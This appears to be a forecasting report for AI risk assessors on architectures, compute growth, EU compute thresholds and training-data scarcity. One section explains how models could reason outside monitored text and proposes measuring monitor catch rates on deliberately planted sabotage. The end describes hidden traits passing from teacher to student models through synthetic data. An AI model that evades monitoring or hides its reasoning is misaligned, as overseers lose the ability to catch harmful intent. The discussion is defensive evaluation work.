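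Suppose that a new design has γ = 0.11 and matches the old one at 10^18 FLOP. It will reduce the compute needed by 1.3× at 10^19, 1.6× at 10^20, 2× at 10^21 and 5× at 10^25. An assessor needs matched runs at several scales to detect this trend, because a single comparison at 10^19 would suggest a minor improvement. Even with several runs, the forecast is sensitive to measurement error. If the measured saving at 10^21 is 1.6× or 2.4× instead of 2×, a straight line on log-log axes from the 10^19 result through that point predicts a saving of 2.6× or 8.7× at 10^25.

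An assessor should also ask for both designs to have the same data and equally careful tuning. Otherwise the new design may do better only because its inventors spent more time on it. Gundlach and colleagues measured γ = 0.093 for their Transformers, while Hoffmann and colleagues had found 0.154 with different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens. That gap is much larger than the one in the example, so an assessor can learn almost nothing about architecture by comparing exponents from two companies' reports.

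Small runs can mislead in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, in which case a developer would probably abandon them too early. The opposite happened with "hyper-connections", which widen the path that carries information between layers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that they had shown promise, but training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers, so it had to constrain the connections mathematically before using them in a large model.

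The move from LSTMs to Transformers seems to have changed the slope of the scaling law, since the compute it saved grew with scale. The evidence for newer designs is much thinner, because developers usually publish a single multiplier or the compute needed at one text length, and neither is enough to show a change in slope. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 2× gain from mixture-of-experts as constant, but they note that the effect might depend on scale if developers add experts as models grow. Developers have been moving in that direction. For example, the active share of parameters fell from 9% in DeepSeek-V2 to about 3% in V4-Pro.

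In one of the bolder claims, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times better "overall scaling efficiency" than Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The figure combines the new architecture with better data and training methods, and Moonshot doesn't explain in the announcement how it measured the gain. If accurate, the figure is close to the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, so it would continue the existing trend.

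DeepSeek's latest results are just as hard to attribute to architecture alone. DeepSeek found V4.1-Flash's base model comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, although the table above shows that V4.1-Flash used less than half the pre-training compute. It credits both better training data and a more efficient design. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI has taken the lead with its architecture so far. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro's reasoning to be three to six months behind the best closed models, and Moonshot AI conceded that Kimi K3 trailed the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall.

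For now, a forecaster can reasonably treat new architectures as part of ordinary algorithmic progress and add some probability of a rare jump. If a developer's own matched training runs show that a new architecture's compute savings keep growing over two or three tenfold increases in compute, the developer's old forecast is no longer reliable.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

A Transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes a token, because information passes through each layer once. On a hard problem, it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that this gives developers a valuable but fragile way to oversee models, since a person or another program can search the written reasoning for signs of harmful intent. This oversight is already incomplete, because a model can leave things out of its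 text or do simple harmful tasks without writing any reasoning, and hidden-state reasoning could remove most of the oversight that remains.

Kimi K3 shows how much a current model can depend on its written reasoning. According to Kimi, the model's output may become "highly unstable" if the surrounding software fails to return all the earlier reasoning to it. This dependence doesn't prove that people can understand the reasoning, since long reinforcement learning could still push a model towards abbreviations or private shorthand.

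A developer can measure how much a new design weakens monitoring before adopting it. It could first test how much the model can do without writing out any reasoning. If the old model needed 5,000 tokens of reasoning to plan a break-in and the new one needs none, a monitor that reads text will miss the planning. The developer could also train copies of both models to sabotage some tasks and count how many attempts the monitor catches. If it catches 90 out of 100 with the old design and 60 with the new one, 40 attempts get through instead of 10, and the developer needs other safeguards to make up for the difference.

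### Do the old safety tests still apply?

DeepSeek's comparison of V3.2 with its predecessor covered benchmarks, user preferences and long texts. None of these shows whether the model still refuses dangerous requests after the change to sparse attention. For instance, the indexer could fail to select a safety instruction from the start of a very long conversation. An assessor can easily test this by placing the same instruction at different distances from a harmful request.

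The software that runs a model can also matter. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that training and inference software can send identical inputs to different experts. DeepSeek had to make both use the same experts to keep reinforcement learning stable. V4.1-Flash sometimes reconstructs part of its cache approximately to save storage, which DeepSeek says has a negligible effect on performance. These differences probably don't change safety much, but a test on the developer's research software doesn't prove that. Evaluators should test the version customers will use. They should also follow the model's technical requirements, because a test of Kimi K3 that discards its earlier reasoning could badly underestimate the model's capabilities.

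Tools that look inside a model need the most work when the architecture changes. For example, a detector may be trained to recognise deception from patterns in one model's internal numbers. Those numbers may mean something else in a new design, so the developer has to retrain the detector and check it on fresh examples.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* does not require companies to repeat assessments that are "still appropriate" to the risks. But it does call for lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life, and suggests defining these by measures such as time, training compute, inference compute or stage of development. The conversion to sparse attention added about 6% to the model's training tokens, so it would not have set off a trigger placed at every doubling of compute. A company can avoid this by also making a change of architecture a trigger.

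### Training without one large site

Training normally needs thousands of chips close together, because they constantly exchange results. DeepSeek trained V3 on one cluster of 2,048 chips. Mixture-of-experts models make this exchange harder, because different chips hold different experts and tokens have to travel between them. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes training these models as fundamentally limited by communication unless engineers design around it.

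According to DeepSeek's figures for V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of connection speed supports about 6.1 × 10^12 operations a second. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second therefore needs about 160 gigabytes per second, about 1,300 times what a one-gigabit internet line provides.

Distributed training avoids most of this traffic by giving each site a complete copy of the model. The sites train separately for perhaps several hundred steps, then exchange and average the changes to their parameters. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 20 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds on a one-gigabit line. If a training step takes ten seconds, exchanging after every step would waste most of the time, while exchanging after every 500 steps would add only about 3%. For DeepSeek-V3, each exchange would take three hours, because the sites have to send changes to all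 671 billion parameters, not just the active ones. Compression can shorten the exchange, but every site still needs enough chips to hold the whole model.

In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/55 of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Others have since started larger runs, so this figure is a lower bound on what the method can do. Reinforcement learning may be easier to distribute, because separate sites can generate attempts independently and send back only the results. If a developer finds a way to train a large mixture-of-experts model over ordinary internet connections, regulators will no longer be able to rely on spotting one huge data centre.

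### What a useful disclosure would contain

Measure 7.5 names novel architectures as something a Model Report may need to cover. "Our new design is 2.5 times more efficient" would tell the AI Office very little. A useful description would let it repeat the main calculations and judge whether other companies' models are about to change too. It would contain:

- the total and active parameters, separately for reading and writing if they differ, along with the training tokens, the FLOP count and how the company treated low-precision operations;
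- matched comparisons with a well-tuned older design at three or more scales, with the same data and with margins of error;
- the compute and memory per token at several text lengths, and the cheapest hardware that can run the model;
- whether others could add the design to an existing open-weight model, and how much training that would take;
- results on dangerous tasks at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of tokens;
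- how much the model can do without written reasoning, and how often monitors catch planted misbehaviour;
- which safety tests the company repeated on the version it will release, and which results it carried over from an older model;
- whether the design makes training across several sites easier, with the largest run the company has completed that way.

Much of this would also help competitors, so a company has a reason to withhold it. The Code says the AI Office will handle what it receives under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. A signatory can therefore give the regulator the full measurements and publish a shorter version without the recipe.

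## How fast is compute growing, and does it still indicate risk?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An assessor can use that trend to judge how soon competitors may train stronger models, and the EU uses a fixed threshold of training compute to identify models for extra scrutiny. Both uses have become harder because leading developers rarely publish the details of their training runs, and some models trained with modest compute now perform nearly as well as the best.

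### How outsiders estimate a training run

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, anyone can estimate its training compute at six FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

Another method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of their maximum speed that they achieve in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024), Meta trained the same model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the chips could have done at most 10^26 operations in that time. The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 therefore implies a utilisation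 of 38%. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates, and guessed a utilisation between 30% and 50%, would have estimated 3 to 5 × 10^25, which is close enough for most purposes.

Developers of closed models usually publish none of these numbers, but they sometimes mention training costs. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI infers between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. In other cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models with published training details, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score.

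Epoch AI checked this last method on models whose training compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so an official relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might have been.

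These errors matter less for long-run trends than for judgements about single models. When compute grows fivefold a year, an estimate that is 2.2 times too high is off by about six months of growth.

### The largest training runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year. Its estimates for two models fit this rate. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26, or 22 times as much in just under two years.

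The rate since then is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) states in a note that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, hardly more than Grok 3.

No careful public estimate of training compute seems to exist for any closed frontier model of 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives an informal estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic. If the training compute record had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 3, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026, three times that estimate. Growth may have slowed as developers moved effort into post-training, the estimate may be too low, or a developer may have completed a larger run without outsiders noticing.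 If the estimate is right and no larger run exists, the record has grown only about twofold a year since Grok 3. Forecasters who need a growth rate for 2026 should probably try both 2× and 5× a year.

### Chips, data centres and money

Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents. A chip with 2.5 times the maximum speed of an H100 counts as 2.5. The table shows how fast the main quantities have been growing.

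| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | about 4× | 2023 to 2025 |
| Largest single data centre, by computing capacity | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, by performance | 2.5× | 2019 to 2025 |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
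| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |

The figure for supercomputers, a doubling every nine months, comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The record for a single data centre has recently risen faster, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI. It stood at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, when xAI (now SpaceXAI) had just opened Colossus 1 in Memphis. By November 2026 the company's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, held the record with 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would slow the doubling time to about 11 months.

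Epoch AI estimates that chip sales grew about 6× in 2023 and have grown about 2.5× a year since. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because developers are running training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the length of frontier runs grows by about 1.4× a year and could reach a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely, since a developer would rather start again with better methods. If run length stopped growing and everything else kept its pace, training compute growth of 5× a year would drop to about 3.6×.

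Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at the five largest American cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

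A forecaster also has to find out who uses the chips. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 but has agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. A forecaster who counted the site as SpaceXAI's would overestimate the compute available to SpaceXAI and underestimate the compute available to Anthropic.

### Final runs, experiments and serving users

Leading AI companies use most of their compute for work other than the final training runs of their models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have had more compute than OpenAI or much less.

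During 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and it sees the same pattern at other companies. A rough calculation suggests that a final training run can use only a small fraction of research compute. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025, averaging perhaps 0.9 million. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, the half used for research and development would perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, more than ten times the largest known training run by any company.

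An assessor should therefore ask what a competitor's new chips are for. Compute for the final training run most directly affects how capable the next model will be. Experiments lead to better methods, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, quoted in Transformer, considers them essential before a company commits to an expensive run. So a company with a lot of compute for experiments could release a better model without a larger final run, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.

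Compute for serving users (inference compute) determines how many copies of a model can work at once and for how long. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4× a year. By November, it had found that capacity for long agent tasks grew 4.6× in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6×, as chips and software became better suited to such tasks. For risks like automated hacking, where results improve with more inference compute, this growth may matter as much as larger training runs.

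### Can the growth continue to 2030?

Epoch AI concluded in August 2024 that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow on its own.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
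|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 to 45 gigawatts | 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the calculation | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last constraint exists because, in training, each batch of text must pass through all the model's layers and back before the next batch can start. Developers can process more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size this helps less and less, so extra chips no longer shorten the run much.

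Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first constraint on compute growth and chips the second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reached a similar conclusion in April 2025. It projected that the leading system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, and described only the power requirement as doubtful, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

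So far, hardware is on course for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. A 300-day run of that size would need about 10 million H100-equivalents, assuming 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. If Hyperion has 3.7 million by January 2028, the largest site would need to grow only 1.6× a year from then to reach 10 million by the start of 2030. There should also be enough chips. Companies sold roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and even if annual sales grew by only half each year, the total sold would reach about 180 million by the end of 2029. Training compute could grow more slowly than it has and still reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, since growth of about 3× a year from Grok 4 would be enough.

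Money looks like a more serious limit on compute growth than it did in 2024, when Epoch AI largely left investment decisions out of its analysis. According to Epoch's May 2026 newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. They had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the world total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total supply.

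For compute to keep quadrupling each year while chip performance per dollar improves 1.49×, investment would have to grow 2.7-fold annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It nevertheless wrote in its November dashboard that the trends appear set to continue through 2030. The two statements are compatible if the leading companies can keep increasing their share until about then.

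Another forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. This is one person's forecast, but Epoch AI also says the present pace can't last without an economic transformation.

For most risk assessments, the next two years matter more than 2030, and they are easier to forecast. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites for the largest training runs of 2027 and 2028 are already under construction, and outsiders can count them.

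### Compute as a first filter

The fullest defence of compute thresholds comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Their case starts from scaling laws: more compute tends to bring more capability, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they fail. Compute also has practical advantages for a regulator:

- A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.
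- The calculation is cheap, and a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's methods.
- Evading the threshold is costly, because a developer that uses less compute will usually get a weaker model.
- Small companies can't afford runs of this size, so the duties fall on those with the money to fulfil them.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder one of risk. They would therefore use it only to decide which developers must notify the authorities and examine their models closely. The examination results would then determine the safeguards. Some errors are tolerable when a threshold is used this way, since the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some testing and paperwork.

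Hooker (2024) questions whether compute tracks risk at all and expects compute thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms make a threshold less useful gradually, so regulators have time to adjust it, and that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. Their reply answers the objection that compute can't measure danger precisely, but it is weaker on dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because a first filter that misses a model gives regulators no reason to examine it.

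Recent models make that problem more pressing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used less than half the EU's compute threshold in pre-training, yet DeepSeek considers its base model comparable to V4-Pro's. V4-Pro was only months behind the best closed models in reasoning. Conversely, Grok 4 had the largest known training run, but Transformer reports that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

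Post-training is the other weak point of compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training compute alone. They argued that established scaling laws cover only pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model), and that developers fine-tune the same model too often to keep recounting. But that was in 2024, before reinforcement learning used a large amount of compute. A threshold that ignores post-training now would leave out a growing share of the compute and much of the new capability.

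Compute remains useful for coarse comparisons. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP is very unlikely to match the best models of 2026, while one trained with 10^26 deserves a close look. But compute can't rank two models trained with 8 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because differences in data, methods and post-training can easily outweigh a factor of 2.5. A company comparing its model with a rival's should rely on test results where it has them and use compute mainly for models that nobody outside the developer has been able to test.

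### The EU's threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. One of the Act's recitals defines training compute more broadly than Heim and Koessler do, including all compute meant to improve the model before release, such as that used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

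By the rule of thumb, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so another 3% would take it over the 10^25 threshold. The rule can be wrong by more than that, so an outside estimate can't show whether the model crosses the threshold. A developer this close to it needs detailed records of every training stage.

The threshold now covers many models that are far from the frontier. GPT-4's training compute was about twice the threshold, while Grok 4's was about 50 times. The European Commission published the Safety and Security chapter in July 2025. The independent experts who chaired its drafting wrote at the time that the threshold may have been suitable when it covered only a handful of models, but that estimates suggested it would cover hundreds within a few years. They thought the duties should apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

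The chairs said the Commission can already respond by updating the threshold, giving developers a fast way to contest the presumption, exploring criteria based on capabilities, and announcing that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

Raising the number is the simplest of these options, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI already sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Among the models with a compute figure in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only Grok 3 and, on a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4 exceed that level. But if compute grows 5× a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only about 17 months of growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030 (61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one). Nobody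 can yet check the 2027 figure, because the developers most likely to have trained such models don't publish their compute.

Algorithmic progress is also a reason to lower the threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the Act came into force in August 2024 would take about 10^24 two years later. A regulator that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold. The chairs' proposal aims to cover only the most advanced models, which requires raising it. This would spare companies whose models add little to what is already available, but it could also leave out an efficient model with a serious capability that its developer has never tested for.

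Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with other measures, such as capability test results or, to catch the most widely used models, the number of users. These can't replace compute as the first filter, because a regulator only learns them after training or release. *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, announces six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models by their compute, generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risks. The Commission says the work informed its guidelines on which developers have duties under the Act.

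## Will training data run out?

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, would need more text than the public web can probably supply if it followed the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. If compute keeps growing at its earlier pace, the largest models may run short of text around 2028. Developers can work around the shortage in several ways, which risk assessors should watch because they affect the abilities and habits a model acquires.

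### How much text is there?

The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), and Villalobos and colleagues (2024) revised it. The revision starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, that gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After simulating the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

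The revision adjusts the 510 trillion tokens in two ways. It assumes that developers can use only 10% to 40% of the text, because much of the web is junk. It also multiplies the usable stock by roughly three to five, because developers can train on the same text several times. Using 20% and a factor of three gives about 300 trillion tokens, the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which summarizes the revision. The 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

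The stock counts as fully used when a single training run needs a dataset of that size. The revision puts the median date at 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The original version forecast that high-quality text would be fully used by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, about half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, and that repeating text does little harm at first. Those two findings moved the date by four years, and another could easily move it again.

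### How demand grows with compute

At 20 training tokens (D) per parameter (N), the rule of thumb C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20, so

D = √(20C/6)

Training with ten times the compute therefore takes only 3.2 times the data. Many developers use more text than the rule implies, so the last column shows the data needed at 100 tokens per parameter.

| Training run | FLOP | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 100 per parameter |
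|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 6 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 91 trillion |
| Forecast point of exhaustion | 5 × 10^28 | 410 trillion | 910 trillion |
| Epoch AI's projection for 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | 820 trillion | 1,800 trillion |

The 2024 forecast still looks reasonable in late 2026. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5× a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2028. At 2× a year, the slower rate suggested in the previous section, it will reach that level in early 2032.

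The biggest uncertainty is how far developers depart from the rule. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as the rule gives for its compute, but this is only 15% of the central estimate of the stock. Epoch AI calculated that developers would use up the whole stock by 2025 if they gave their largest models 100 times the recommended ratio. No published training run has come close to using the whole stock, although the leading closed developers don't reveal their figures.

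Progress wouldn't stop when the text ran out. Developers could keep training larger models on the same data, and Epoch AI estimates that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress levelled off.

Some kinds of text are already scarce. Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and China plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists high-quality code, mathematics and medical data as acutely scarce.

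### Training on the same text again

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* tested repetition on more than 400 models. One with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model after one pass over 178 billion. Beyond that, each pass adds less. The fitted formula is

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

where U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, and sixteen are worth 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than sixteen.

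This formula is too optimistic because it allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. A second pass was nearly as good as fresh text, but the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. For a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one.

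Their result is close to the factor of three used above to adjust the estimate of the stock. At 20 tokens per parameter, five or six passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over a little more than three times as much fresh text. But all these models are much smaller than those that might exhaust the web.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a developer could get from limited text with unlimited compute. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages the model from memorising its text. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that combining these methods on 200 million tokens could match an ordinary recipe, already tuned for repeated data, that used 5.17 times as many tokens. That estimate assumes an unlimited number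 of unlimitedly large models. The best combination they actually trained matched the ordinary recipe with 3.75 times as many tokens.

If the 5.17× gain held at the frontier, it would offset about 27 times more compute, because demand for data grows with the square root of compute. With compute growing 5× a year, that would postpone the shortage by about two years. It is far from certain that the gain would hold, since the largest dataset in the experiments had 1.6 billion tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also notes that the best recipe can need too many sequential training steps to finish in a reasonable time.

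### When does synthetic data degrade a model?

AI models can produce plenty of synthetic text. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. The concern is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually reflect the original human data less accurately. A model tends to underproduce rare facts and unusual phrasing, so its successor sees fewer of them and produces even fewer. *Context Collapse* (2026) surveys this research, including a proof that under certain assumptions even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. It also concludes that developers can avoid the catastrophic outcomes if they keep accumulating real data alongside synthetic data.

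Practical experiments are more encouraging. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When a third of the training text was web pages rephrased by another model, training at larger data budgets reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary web text. Training only on textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from scratch gave clearly worse results, and mixtures containing such chapters showed patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. Rephrasing probably works better because each page is still based on human writing.

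Nobody knows whether larger models tolerate more synthetic training data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models stayed within 3% of their normal performance with up to 20% synthetic data, and that larger models tolerated about twice the share that smaller ones did. Kang and colleagues found that a high share of synthetic data was slightly worse for larger models. Neither study tested models above 12 billion parameters or followed many generations of models trained on one another's output.

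Synthetic data is most dependable where a program can check it, as with proofs and code, since a developer can discard the mistakes.

### Buying data, and using more than text

Private text is plentiful but hard to get. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would gravely violate users' privacy. Rival companies also own different parts of it.

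Licensed text is easier to obtain and increasingly necessary. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of major news sites now block AI companies' crawlers. It puts News Corp's licensing deals at roughly $400 million and Reddit's at about $60 million a year. These deals provide quality and legal certainty more than volume. Developers could not easily commission enough new text either. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

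Paying experts for data makes more sense for a narrow subject, and the market for such data is growing fast. Snorkel AI, which sells expert-designed datasets, saw its valuation triple within a year to over $3.5 billion, according to *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (Yao, 2026).

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and video to 1,350 trillion. That is too little to prevent a shortage, even if a token of video were as useful for training a language model as a token of text. Scientific measurements such as genome sequences are far more abundant, but researchers have yet to show that training on them makes models much better at language.

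### Tasks as a source of data

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks. Each round of Xiaomi's training yielded roughly 3 billion tokens from only 1,568 tasks. Good tasks with checks that the model can't game are therefore the scarce resource.

Models can write tasks too, up to a point. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixed synthetic tasks with real ones and measured success on tasks kept out of training. As the ratio of synthetic to real tasks increased, success rose and then declined. For one method, at about three synthetic tasks per real one, success was 5% below the level reached with real tasks alone. Methods whose tasks drifted from the real ones faster reached that point sooner. A developer that wants to train a model to be much better at hacking may therefore still need people to build realistic networks for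 it to attack.

### A general shortage can hide a specific danger

Even if data is running out, the next model could be much more dangerous, because a dataset far too small to affect general progress can greatly improve one skill. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 24% on three mathematics tests. They trained eight copies of it repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged the copies' predictions, which raised the score to 41%. Ordinary training on 73 billion tokens from the same collection reached 39%. The 4 billion tokens are 1/75,000 of the estimated stock of public text.

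Assessors should not assume the same gain for pathogens, because mathematics is an unusually convenient subject. But to forecast a dangerous capability, they should still ask what specialised data and tasks developers are buying for it. For example, a company's recent order for 5,000 hacking exercises would be better evidence of its next model's cyber skills than any estimate of how much text exists in the world.

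### Traits that pass through synthetic data

A model that writes training data may pass on habits that nobody can see in the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too.

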